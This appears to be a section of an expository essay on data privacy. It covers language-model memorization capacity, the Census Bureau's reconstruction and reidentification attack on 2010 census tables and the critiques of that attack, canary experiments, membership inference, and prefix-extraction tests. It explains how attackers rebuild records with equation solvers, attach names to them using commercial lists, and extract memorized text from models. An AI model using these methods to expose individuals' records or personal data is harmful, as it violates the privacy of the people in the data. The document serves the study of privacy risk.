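The best counter-argument is about how much a model can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. If a trained model gives a sequence the probability *p*, someone with access to the model can encode the sequence in −log₂ *p* bits, and the difference from 704 is the amount the model has stored. As they added sequences, the total stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

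They describe this as a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights. The figure depends on the setup, and other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and a different family of models, and got about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for one adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, and also describes its figures as lower bounds.

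Morris and colleagues' estimate implies that a model with eight billion parameters can store up to 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes of text per token, that is 60 terabytes, so the model could hold at most 0.006% of it. Morris and colleagues put the same data at around 7 terabytes on disk, which would raise the share to 0.05%. Either way, the objection is right about nearly all of the text.

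Although 3.6 gigabytes is only 0.006% of the training data, it is enough for 60 million records of 60 bytes each, roughly the length of a name, a street address and a phone number. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, there would be room for 13 million. These figures are upper limits, since they assume that the model uses all its capacity for contact details and none for grammar, facts or computer code. They are also rough, because the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may be too low and because a model that has learned common names and streets needs fewer bits for each record.

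Training doesn't spread the model's capacity evenly across the data. If it did, every thousand tokens would get about two bits, too few to recover a phone number. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more deduplicated English web text than it could hold. The sequences it memorized most were those with the rarest words. Of the 20 most memorized, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token.

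In the same study, the amount stored about a typical text falls as the training set grows, and Morris and colleagues predict that membership inference on the average text is no better than guessing for most modern models. These results don't show that any one person is protected, because that person may have written an unusual text like the Japanese sequence.

Differences between whole books can be just as large. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, on books from its training data. They found that it had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of the novel *Killer Instinct*, so an average of the two would not accurately describe either book.

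### Where the comparison with tables breaks down

Weights and tables are both computed from sums over records. If training ended exactly at a minimum of the loss, each weight would give one equation about the training data, as each coefficient of a logistic regression does. But training normally stops earlier, and the result also depends on the random starting weights and the order of the passages. Unlike a table cell, which reports a known statistic, a weight therefore doesn't correspond to any statistic that an attacker could write down.

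Eight billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes at four bytes each. The training text, even compressed to a tenth of its size, would fill six terabytes, almost 190 times as much. There are far more possible collections of text that size than possible settings of the weights, so many different collections must lead to the same model, and no attacker can recover all of the training data from the weights. For a small census block, the published statistics can instead be larger than the records behind them, as they were for the 16 residents in Jefferson County. The Dinur–Nissim theorem shows that nearly everyone's secret can be reconstructed from accurate enough counts, but it has no known counterpart for the weights of a language model.

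A model that can't reconstruct all of its training data can still store parts of it. A statistical agency that adds the same amount of noise to every count blurs everyone's record to a similar degree, but training loses information unevenly. It can discard the wording of a million news reports and still keep one unusual line word for word.

### Storing a record and being able to extract it

Brown and colleagues measure storage as information, and they point out that their theorem doesn't show whether a practical attacker could recover anything. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, show that a release can contain much of the information in the data without letting an attacker reconstruct the records. Suppose each record is a row of random bits, and the release states only whether the two bits in each neighboring pair are equal.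 This reveals half of the information in the data. Anyone who already has a long record can tell almost with certainty whether it belongs to the data. Yet every bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and no attacker can guess noticeably more than half of any record.

Language models are less likely to store text in such a harmless form, because they have to predict the next token, and the published pairs would be useless for predicting the first bit of a pair. A model that does well on Brown and colleagues' next-symbol task must predict most bits correctly, so an attacker who knows the group's name can give it to the model and let the model continue. Brown and colleagues also attacked logistic regressions and simple neural networks that they had trained on artificial data for their yes-or-no task. Using only the models' answers to queries, they recovered on average more than 97% of the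 bits of the lone examples.

An attacker's prior knowledge also matters. Kaplan and colleagues propose a test in which the attacker sees the published result and names a record. The result is safe if that record is not much more likely to be in the actual data than in a fresh dataset from the same source, so naming a record that nearly every such dataset contains doesn't count as an attack. The approach is Bayesian because it treats the attacker as uncertain about the source itself.

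For one standard family of random yes-or-no data, they prove that an exact average is safe against an attacker with no other information. An attacker who knows every record but one can subtract the known records from the total to find the last one, as with the ten salaries. Adding noise to the average prevents this. Under a refined version of the test, a noisy average protects any record about which the attacker knew little beforehand, whatever else the attacker knows. A noisy average doesn't prevent membership inference, since someone who holds two candidate records may still be able to tell which one is in the data.

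With a language model, an attacker can supply such knowledge in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 50-token passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50 tokens exactly as printed. They counted a continuation as memorized if it was more likely than any comparable continuation in a book the same author published after the model was trained. This test produced the 68.5% figure. But only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For the least likely of the memorized passages, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

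## The reconstruction of the 2010 United States census

The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them, nearly 500 for each person. The Dinur–Nissim theorem suggests that publishing so many accurate figures endangers privacy. Abowd and colleagues, most of them current or former Bureau staff, tested whether this was true of the Bureau's ordinary tables. They attacked the tables as an outsider would, then used the confidential records to check how often the attack was right. The Bureau relied on early results from this work when it chose differential privacy for the 2020 census. Many users of census data objected to that choice, so the attack has had unusually hostile readers.

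### Turning tables into equations

The attack used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. Eighteen describe census blocks, and 16 describe census tracts, which are groups of neighboring blocks with about 4,000 residents on average. Abowd and colleagues tried to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) from these tables. People can tick one or more of six racial categories, which allows 63 answers on race, or 126 on race and ethnicity together.

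Two of the block tables together give the exact number of men and women on each block in each of 38 age bands. The bands are single years up to age 21, then ranges of two to five years, then 85 and over. An attacker can therefore write out one row for every resident with the correct block, sex and age band, and only has to work out race and ethnicity.

To do that, the attacker sets up an unknown for every possible type of record, such as the number of non-Hispanic Asian women aged 30 to 34 on a given block. Each published figure is the sum of certain unknowns, so the whole system of equations is

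A**x** = **c**,

where **x** lists the unknown counts, **c** lists the published figures, and A is a grid of ones and zeros marking which unknowns each figure covers. Every unknown has to be a whole number, and none can be negative.

The tables supply about five billion independent equations, but with ages in single years there are about 161 billion unknowns, one for each possible type of record in each inhabited block. Reconstruction is still possible because counts cannot be negative. If a published count is zero, every unknown it covers must also be zero, and in a small block nearly every count is zero.

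The block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with its twelve Black and four White residents, shows how this works. With 38 age bands there are 9,576 possible types of record for a block, and 16 people can belong to at most 16 of them. For men aged 67 to 69, the block's tables imply three equations:

men aged 67–69, all 126 answers added together = 1

men aged 67–69, White alone = 1

men aged 67–69, White alone and not Hispanic = 1

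The first two show that a man of that age must be White alone, and the third shows that he isn't Hispanic. This completes his record, and the remaining equations determine the other 15 residents' records in the same way.

A patient person could solve this block by hand. In larger blocks the equations depend on one another, so Abowd and colleagues solved them with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. They solved one tract at a time, together with all its blocks, because the tract tables give age in single years and can narrow the possibilities within a block. Where several sets of records fitted, the program returned one arbitrarily. The researchers did not try to choose the most plausible set, though a determined attacker presumably would. A version that used only the block tables and solved each block separately was slightly less accurate.

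### Solution variability

A set of records that fits the tables may still be wrong. In a hypothetical block of 40 people, the tables determine every record except those of four women, one Black and one Asian in each of two age bands, 30 to 34 and 40 to 44. The tables show that one of the women in each band is Hispanic, and that one of these two is Black and the other Asian. Either the younger Black woman and the older Asian woman are Hispanic, or the younger Asian woman and the older Black woman are. Both possibilities fit the block tables, because the tables break down age and sex by ethnicity for White residents but not for other races.

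Abowd and colleagues measured this kind of doubt by running the solver a second time. Having found one solution for a block, they asked for another that also fitted the tables but differed from the first in as many records as possible. They call the result solution variability:

solution variability = 100 × (largest possible number of differing records) / (number of residents)

In the invented block, all four women's records change between the two solutions, so the solution variability is 4/40, or 10%. When the variability is zero, only one solution exists. The confidential records used to make the tables are always one of the solutions, so a unique solution must be correct. Because the calculation uses only published figures, an outsider can prove that such a reconstruction is correct without seeing any confidential records.

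Solution variability was zero, meaning the solution was unique, in 70% of inhabited blocks, which were home to 97.2 million people. Smaller blocks were much more likely to have a unique solution. Among people in blocks with fewer than ten residents, 99.3% lived in a block with a unique solution. The share was 71.6% for blocks of 10 to 49 people, 31.1% for blocks of 50 to 99, and about 1% for blocks of 1,000 or more.

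Abowd and colleagues proved that, for the country as a whole, any two solutions differ in at most 20.1% of records. They obtained this limit by doubling the greatest distance from one starting solution, which averaged 10.0%, since two other solutions might lie in opposite directions from it. The limit errs in the Bureau's favor because it counts a record as different if even one fact changes, and because it comes from a simplified problem that allows more solutions than the real one. Adding tables can only lower the limit. An earlier run without two of the race tables had found unique solutions for 82.9 million people, so adding those tables exposed 14.3 million more.

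Before computing any table, the Bureau swapped the locations of some households, choosing pairs with the same number of people and the same number of adults. It was more likely to swap households in small blocks and those with a member whose race was unique on the block. The equations therefore reconstruct the swapped file, and a "correct" record is one that matches it. An outsider can be certain that a record is in that file, but not that it describes somebody who lived on the block.

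Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstruction with the confidential data. It matched the swapped file on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity for 95.2% of records, and matched people's original records, after the Bureau's routine editing but before swapping, for 91.9%. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, it reproduced the swapped file almost perfectly but matched only 74.0% of the original records, because the Bureau had concentrated its swaps there. When they required exact age in years instead of an age band, agreement with the swapped file fell to 48.5%.

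### Attaching names

To reidentify the reconstructed records, an attacker needs a list of people with their names, addresses, sexes and ages, which data brokers sell. Abowd and colleagues used two such lists. One combined files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial suppliers between 2009 and 2011. It covered 286.7 million people on blocks in the census, but only 37.1% of its entries agreed with a census record on the person, block, sex and age band. The other list held the same kinds of facts for 276 million people, taken from the census itself. No outsider had that list, and it represents an attacker with nearly perfect information, or a neighbor who knows who lives on the street.

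The linking program searched each block for a reconstructed record and a named person of the same sex and age. It then tried to match the remaining records using age bands instead of exact ages. It used each record and each person only once. When it found a match, it copied the race and ethnicity from the record to the name. The researchers then looked up that person's confidential census record and counted the match as correct only if everything agreed.

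They compared the attack with two ways of guessing. Majority guessing assigns everyone the most common combination of race and ethnicity on their block. Proportional guessing picks a combination at random according to the block's makeup, so on a block that is 75% Black, it picks "Black" three times in four. Both methods use published counts that include the person whose race and ethnicity are being guessed, which makes them slightly more accurate than they would be in a true leave-one-out comparison.

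| Share of matches that were correct | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, census list | Most exposed group, commercial list | Most exposed group, census list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidential records | 49.4% | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Majority guess | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Proportional guess | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

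### No better than guessing?

The first two columns show that, across the whole population, simple guessing does about as well as the attack. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper (2022), and separately Paul Francis (2022), noticed this when the Bureau had published only overall results. With the commercial list, the attack matched 166.1 million people and was right about 68.5 million of them, or 41.2%. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each person's block, without using the reconstruction, would have been right 45.9% of the time. Even with the census list, the attack beat this majority guess by only 1.3 percentage points.

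Abowd and colleagues concede these figures, although they say that Ruggles and Van Riper inflated their own match rates by letting one common record match many people. The concession matters because the Bureau had earlier publicized totals in the tens or hundreds of millions. An attacker could have made most of those "reidentifications" from the block's racial makeup alone, because American neighborhoods are segregated enough that guessing the majority race is usually correct.

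However, the top row of the table shows why the overall rate isn't enough to judge whether the census tables were safe. If the Bureau had published its confidential records with only the names removed, an attacker with the commercial list would have been right 49.4% of the time, just 3.5 points better than the majority guess. By this measure, publishing everybody's answers would look almost harmless. The commercial list was so inaccurate that it limited the success of every method, and most people belong to the majority on their block, so the majority guess works for them anyway.

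Abowd and colleagues also answer Christopher Kenny and co-authors (2021), arguing that these critics neglected the distinction behind the leave-one-out comparison, which matters most for people who do not fit the general pattern.

### People who differ from their neighbors

The last two columns of the table cover people whose block had a unique solution, who shared their sex and age band with nobody else on the block, and whose race and ethnicity differed from the block's most common combination. The 67-to-69-year-old in Jefferson County, a White man on a mostly Black block, has a record of this kind. For this group, the attack was right about 95% of the time with either list, compared with 2.5% to 3.3% for the majority guess and about 20% for the proportional guess.

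The majority guess scores near zero because Abowd and colleagues chose a group made up only of people who differ from the majority. The proportional guess is a fairer comparison, and the attack still scores about 75 points higher. Very little except the person's own record could explain that gap.

A case from Montana is more extreme than the one in Alabama. In Montana, 87.8% of residents were White alone and not Hispanic, but one resident, on a block of 15 people, had reported being White, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Nobody would guess that combination. Only 7,460 non-Hispanic people in the whole country reported it, too few for the Bureau to have shown it as a separate category in its published microdata, but the tables still revealed it.

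According to the paper's abstract, an attacker can correctly infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people "with 95% accuracy", but the 95% applies only to those the attack matched to a record. With the census list, the attack matched 2.418 million of the 3.364 million people in the group and inferred race and ethnicity correctly for 2.301 million, which is 95% of those matched and 68% of the group. The remaining 946,000 people in the group had no match, presumably in most cases because swapping had moved their household's record to another block. With the commercial list, 908,000 of the group appeared at the right block, 587,000 of those had a match, and 560,000 of the matches were correct.

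Swapping therefore protected many people in this group by removing their records from the block, but it hardly affected the reliability of the remaining matches. An attacker could trust a match even without knowing which households the Bureau had swapped.

An outside attacker's success rate could also be somewhat lower than 95%. Abowd and colleagues used people's confidential answers to identify those who differed from the majority, but an outsider would have to use the reconstructed records, some of which describe households that the Bureau had swapped in from elsewhere. The published figures do not show how much this might lower the success rate.

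People outside this group were also exposed, though less reliably. Abowd and colleagues identified 23.8 million people who differed from the majority on blocks with fewer than 100 residents. This total included people on blocks without a unique solution and people who shared their sex and age with someone else on the block. Matches for these 23.8 million people were correct more than half the time and beat proportional guessing by at least 32.6 percentage points.

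### Many reconstructions of the same tract

Krishnamurty Muralidhar, a business professor at the University of Oklahoma, argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. If so, the Bureau could refute any claimed reidentification by producing another reconstruction that fits equally well.

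The argument rests on an example from Laramie County, Wyoming. One tract had 338 men aged 25 to 29, of whom 13 were Black and not Hispanic. The tract tables show how many of the 13 were each age, but the block tables give only the 25 to 29 band. The ages can be assigned to the 13 men in 308,880 ways that all fit the tables. Muralidhar shuffled the ages of all 338 men to make ten reconstructions and linked each to an invented list of names, first by exact age and then allowing an error of one year. Each time, between 76% and 81% of the records matched a name. But on average, any two reconstructions gave a record the same name only 16% of the time, and no record matched the same name in all ten.

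This objection is sound for any claim that depends on exact age, and the 48.5% agreement on exact age supports it. It does not affect the results for people who were alone in their age band. In all ten reconstructions, a man's block, sex, age band and race stay the same, and only his year of age varies between 25 and 29. In 26 of the Wyoming blocks, the band contained only one man. When linking failed for him, it was because the shuffle had given him an age more than a year from his true age, so the rule rejected the only possible match. An attacker who linked by age band would have named him correctly in all ten reconstructions. Abowd and colleagues define uniqueness by age band for their most exposed group, and their solution variability measures uncertainty about race and ethnicity with age held to the same bands.

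Muralidhar's argument is stronger where several people share a sex and age band. One of the Wyoming blocks had about a dozen White men aged 25 to 29 and one Asian man. The tables reveal that an Asian man of that age lives there, but a list of names and ages doesn't show which of the men he is. This probably accounts for much of the drop in accuracy outside the most exposed group. With the census list, the attack was right 68.5% of the time for everyone who differed from the majority on a block with a unique solution, including people who shared their sex and age band with a neighbor.

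### Ranking reconstructed records by confidence

Blocks with a unique solution cover fewer than a third of the population. In the other blocks, an attacker can't be certain which reconstructed records are correct. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to rank these records by confidence without proving that any of them is correct.

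Their method starts with random records and computes the statistics those records would produce. It then adjusts the records step by step to bring these statistics closer to the published ones, much as training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. During the adjustments, values can fall between categories, such as halfway between male and female, and the program rounds them to real categories at the end. Because the starting records, the adjustments and the rounding all involve chance, each run gives a different result. The attacker runs the method many times and ranks each combination of values by how often it appears.

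The reasoning behind the ranking is Bayesian. If every run were a random draw from all the datasets that fit the published figures, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, the attacker could treat the true dataset as one more such draw. A record that appeared in 95% of the runs would then have about a 95% chance of being in the true data. Real runs are not perfect draws, so the ranking is a heuristic, and Dick and colleagues had to test it.

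The researchers tested the attack on artificial records that the Census Bureau had made to resemble the 2010 census, using nearly the same tables as the Bureau's own attack. They ran it on an ordinary desktop computer. For comparison, they drew records at random from the population of the country, state, county, tract or block. These samples show how many matches an attacker would get just from knowing what sort of people live in a place. Starting from random records, the attack recovered more true combinations than every comparison sample except the one drawn from the block's own population. When it started from one of the comparison samples instead, it consistently beat that sample, so the published statistics must have added information about the particular dataset.

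In *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel, Muralidhar and colleagues (2023) reran these experiments with the same code and data. They found that the top-ranked records were the most common. If ten people on a block share the same sex, age and race, their record turns up in nearly every run, but finding it doesn't single out any of the ten. The reconstruction tended to miss rare records, which could expose somebody. Dick and colleagues had counted each combination once, however many people shared it, so their success rates did not distinguish common records from rare ones.

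The objection seems right, and it agrees with the leave-one-out comparison, because if one of the ten people is removed, the other nine still give the same record. It considerably weakens the suggestion by Dick and colleagues that criminals could use the ranking to choose targets for identity theft. It does not apply to solution variability, which can certify a record whether it belongs to one person or ten.

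Sánchez and colleagues also make broader, less convincing objections. They point out that an attacker can recover only swapped records, never the originals, so reconstruction is harmless if swapping gave enough protection. But the 95% success rate, which Abowd and colleagues measured against people's original records, suggests that swapping did not protect the most exposed group enough.

They also argue that reconstruction doesn't require a solver. In one Alabama tract, the tables show nine White boys under the age of one, seven of them not Hispanic, so the other two are Hispanic. Repeating such subtractions rebuilds the swapped file for a whole tract, and clerks could have done it a century ago. This is a reasonable answer to the Bureau's claim that modern computing had created a new danger. But it weakens the defense of the tables, because a reconstruction that anyone can do by hand is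 a greater risk than one that needs special software.

The remaining objection is that the reconstructed records are incomplete. The attack inferred only race and ethnicity, which many people would not mind a stranger learning. Sánchez and colleagues argue that no method could recover the most private item on the form, a person's relationship to the head of the household, because the Bureau published it only in separate household tables. Abowd and colleagues name tables that appear to overcome this limitation. These tables count 20 kinds of relationship, including adopted children and people who live alone, across each block's entire population, with separate versions for the main racial groups, for children and for people aged 65 and over. An attacker could add those counts as further equations, but the researchers sketched this extension without running it.

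## Training experiments that measure memorization

An exact leave-one-out comparison was impractical for the census, but researchers who train their own language models choose the training data, so they can run one or approximate it.

### Planted canaries

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced canaries, invented texts that researchers plant in training data and later look for in the model. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they prompted the model with "My social security number is 078-", its most likely continuation was the rest of the number. Neither spare capacity nor excessive training explains this, because the model was much smaller than its training data and they stopped training when it predicted new text best. However, small models of that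 period were usually trained on the same data many times, while large models today are often trained on it only once.

A high probability for one number proves little by itself, because a model may favor some digits over others. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared each canary with every other text they could have planted in its place. For "The random number is 281265017" there are a billion possibilities. The model gave the planted number the highest probability of all, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differs from it by one digit. Their measure, called exposure, is

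exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one).

A canary that ranks first among a billion has an exposure of about 30. One that was never in the training data should rank in the top half about half the time, so its median exposure is about 1. Nothing else in the data can predict a random number, just as nothing else could predict the coin-flip secrets in the Dinur–Nissim attack. A high rank must therefore come from training on the canary itself, so the researchers don't need to train a second model without it.

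Canaries are useful only if a model treats them as it treats real records. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), found that small changes in canary design can reverse the result. The study covers fine-tuning, in which developers further train an already capable model on pairs of inputs and desired replies, penalizing only errors in the reply. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model of about 20 billion parameters, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They included 64 canaries, each linking an invented customer to a random four-digit code that the reply had to contain. In one version the code also appeared in the input, and in the other the input had a blank in its place.

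When the input contained the code, median exposure was still below 1.2, close to chance, after each canary had appeared 64 times. The model had learned to copy the code from the input, and when the researchers put a different code there, it reproduced that one every time. When they blanked out the code, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 after 16 appearances. A developer who tested only canaries with the code in the input would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't memorize codes.

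Exposure also depended on the other canaries in the data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the others also appeared four times, and the maximum when some appeared more often. Timing had opposite effects depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At a constant rate, median exposure rose from 3.7 for canaries in the first fifth of training to the maximum for those in the last fifth. When the rate shrank during training, median exposure fell from 8.8 to 1.3 between the same two groups. A low exposure in one such test is therefore weak evidence about real records that appear in a different form or at a different time.

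### Training with and without a text

Real documents, unlike random numbers, don't come with a list of equally likely alternatives. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) instead compared models trained with and without each document. Retraining once for every document would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document, and the other 300 had not. Each document's score was the average share of its tokens that the first group predicted correctly minus the average share for the second group, which extends Feldman's measure of label memorization to whole texts.

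A press release in capital letters scored 0.65. A news item generated from a template about stock options scored 0.04, because the data contained near-copies about other companies and models could predict its wording without training on it. That low score is right for the document, but low scores can be misleading for a person whose address is on several pages, since each page may score low even if the model has learned the address. The scores probably don't carry over to today's large models, because the models in this experiment each went through their training data 60 times.

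In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used the same approach with larger models. They trained pairs of models with one or eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these added texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The larger models memorized texts after fewer repeats. For the same number of repeats, models trained on more data memorized the texts less strongly, so memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training data.

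Many of the biographies were artificial and listed facts such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. With the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who had most of a biography could almost always infer a missing fact if the biography had appeared 16 times. An attacker with only the name did much worse. When Wei and colleagues inserted differently worded versions of each biography instead of copies, the facts remained recoverable, and at high repeat counts the larger model revealed more of them from the name alone. A person's exposure therefore depends on how often a fact appears, even if every page words it differently.

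Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to a leave-one-out comparison on a developer's own training run. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data it used to train its OLMo 2 models and the order in which it used that data. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter version, replacing about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They used the institute's original model as the version trained without the inserted documents.

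Inserting a new document once made each of its tokens on average about 2% more probable than in the matched document left out. The inserted document gained more in 85% of pairs, so a single appearance has a measurable effect. But scientific papers left out of training also became about 4% more probable per token, presumably because the model had trained on so many other papers. Without the matched documents, the researchers would have mistaken this general learning for memorization. The effect of insertion grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and at 32 copies each token of a paper was about twice as probable.

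Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive texts early in training, because texts inserted only in the first quarter left no measurable memorization in their finished models. The OLMo experiment suggests that this doesn't always work. Documents inserted early lost at least 79% of their peak effect, but their final effect was no weaker than that of later documents. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so early documents had a much stronger effect to begin with. The further training that turns such a model into an assistant preserved 89% of the average effect.

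### Membership inference on language models

Membership inference on a language model relies on the trace a document leaves in the model during training. The simplest form checks whether the model gives a document an unusually high probability. Researchers often score an attack by how frequently it ranks a training document above one from outside the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

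Several early studies reported success rates of about 80%, but their tests were flawed. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after 2023 as non-training documents. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and co-authors exposed the flaw in this test with a program that only counted words and never used the language model. The program identified 94.7% of the training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, because writing about 2023 differs from writing about 2016.

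Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia, a family of open models trained on text in random order. They took a version saved partway through training and compared passages it had already trained on with passages it had not yet reached. Given one passage of each kind, six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters ranked the pair correctly 49% to 51% of the time.

These attacks had no baseline for how probable a document would be under a model trained without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to supply one. When they trained each model in one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for its size, their attack ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly, and only 55% for the largest model.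 Two passes over half as much data raised the figure for one small model from 62% to 74%. Wei and colleagues found that simpler attacks on the Hubble models also did better on repeated text. On the largest Hubble model, the best attack ranked 57% of pairs correctly for biographies that appeared once and about 90% for those that appeared 16 times.

Ranking pairs is also easier than making a reliable accusation. Banaei and colleagues ranked 77% of pairs correctly, but they used the OLMo model trained without the documents, which no real attacker would have. Even with this advantage, they detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents when they limited false alarms to 1% of the outside ones. If one candidate in 500 had been in the data, more than 99 of every 100 accusations would be wrong. A refined score raised detection to 8.8%.

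Some documents were much easier to detect than average. Detection rose to 52% for posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, when they were given a separate threshold. These posts are short and often formulaic, so their scores vary less. They are also closer than scientific papers to what private individuals write. Combining documents also helps an attacker. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. A person's posts may therefore be easier to detect together than individually, if the attacker has comparable posts from outside the training data and a suitable comparison model.

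Weak membership inference doesn't show that extraction will fail, since the two attacks measure different things. Hayes and colleagues identified the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores for one model, and 713 of them were in its training data. Yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these.

### Prompting with the start of a known text

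Training hundreds of models isn't feasible at the size of commercial systems, so researchers usually run a prefix test instead. They give a finished model the beginning of a training text and check whether it produces the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues counted a text as extractable if the model's most likely next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to six billion parameters, on its public training collection, the Pile.

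Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable texts by 19 percentage points. Texts that occurred more often in the Pile were more likely to be extractable, though some with only a few copies were extractable too. Longer prompts also made more texts extractable. The largest model completed 33% of the texts after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. Because the sample deliberately included many repeated texts, these percentages show trends but don't measure how much of the whole Pile the models had memorized. The researchers estimated that the six-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of it.

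Because models complete more memorized text when given longer prompts, a test with short prompts can miss some of it, and an outsider who has little of a document may be unable to extract the rest. In practice, other text often precedes the prompt, such as instructions or search results. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed related or unrelated documents before 50,000 passages from the web-crawl part of the Pile. The extra text usually lowered the number of passages that three open models could complete. Passages far above the threshold for counting as extractable almost always stayed above it, while some near it became extractable only with the added text. They did not run the same test on text from outside the training data, so some of the stable passages may be boilerplate that almost any capable model could complete.

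### When a match only shows that a text was predictable

A model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8" without having memorized the sequence. Carlini and colleagues estimated how often this happens by giving the prompts they had used on GPT-Neo to GPT-2, a family of similar models trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the texts, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

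Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found training texts that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the texts. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments in the data, and others followed a simple pattern. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly overlapped with the texts, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same test with an OLMo 2 model and found that many of the texts the model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate.

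These explanations have different consequences for privacy. A model that completes a text only because it can count exposes nobody's information. But if it completes someone's address from a slightly different copy of the same page, that person is as exposed as if the exact page had been in the data. So the result from Liu and colleagues makes a match weaker evidence that one exact text was used, but does much less to show that the model has kept only general patterns.

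Cooper and colleagues argue that output matching the training data is evidence of memorization only when compared with results from the same test on similar text that could not have been in that data. In their extreme example, the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Models can do this equally well with training text and new text, so success is not evidence of memorization. A published method that searches for a short prompt to produce a given quotation has a similar weakness. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues also made it work for a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

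For a more realistic test, the researchers used the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from entries dated before the end of its training data and half from entries dated afterward. The model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The rate for the new passages was 1.84% after a slight adjustment for the limited sample, or about 24% as high. A study that tested only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorization.

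With endings of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, in a passage that turned out to contain text from the training data. Longer endings produce fewer matches, but nearly all of those matches are evidence of memorization.

The same method can use the probability of an ending instead of a yes-or-no match. If *N* new passages serve as the comparison, the model's result for a suspected training passage gets the value

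p = (1 + number of new passages with an ending at least as probable) / (*N* + 1).

If four of 5,000 new endings are at least as probable as the suspected one, p is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A researcher who claims memorization only when p is at most 0.1% will wrongly flag a new passage no more than about once in 1,000 tests. This guarantee holds only if the new passages are comparable in source, format and length. It also applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests a million passages should still expect false alarms.

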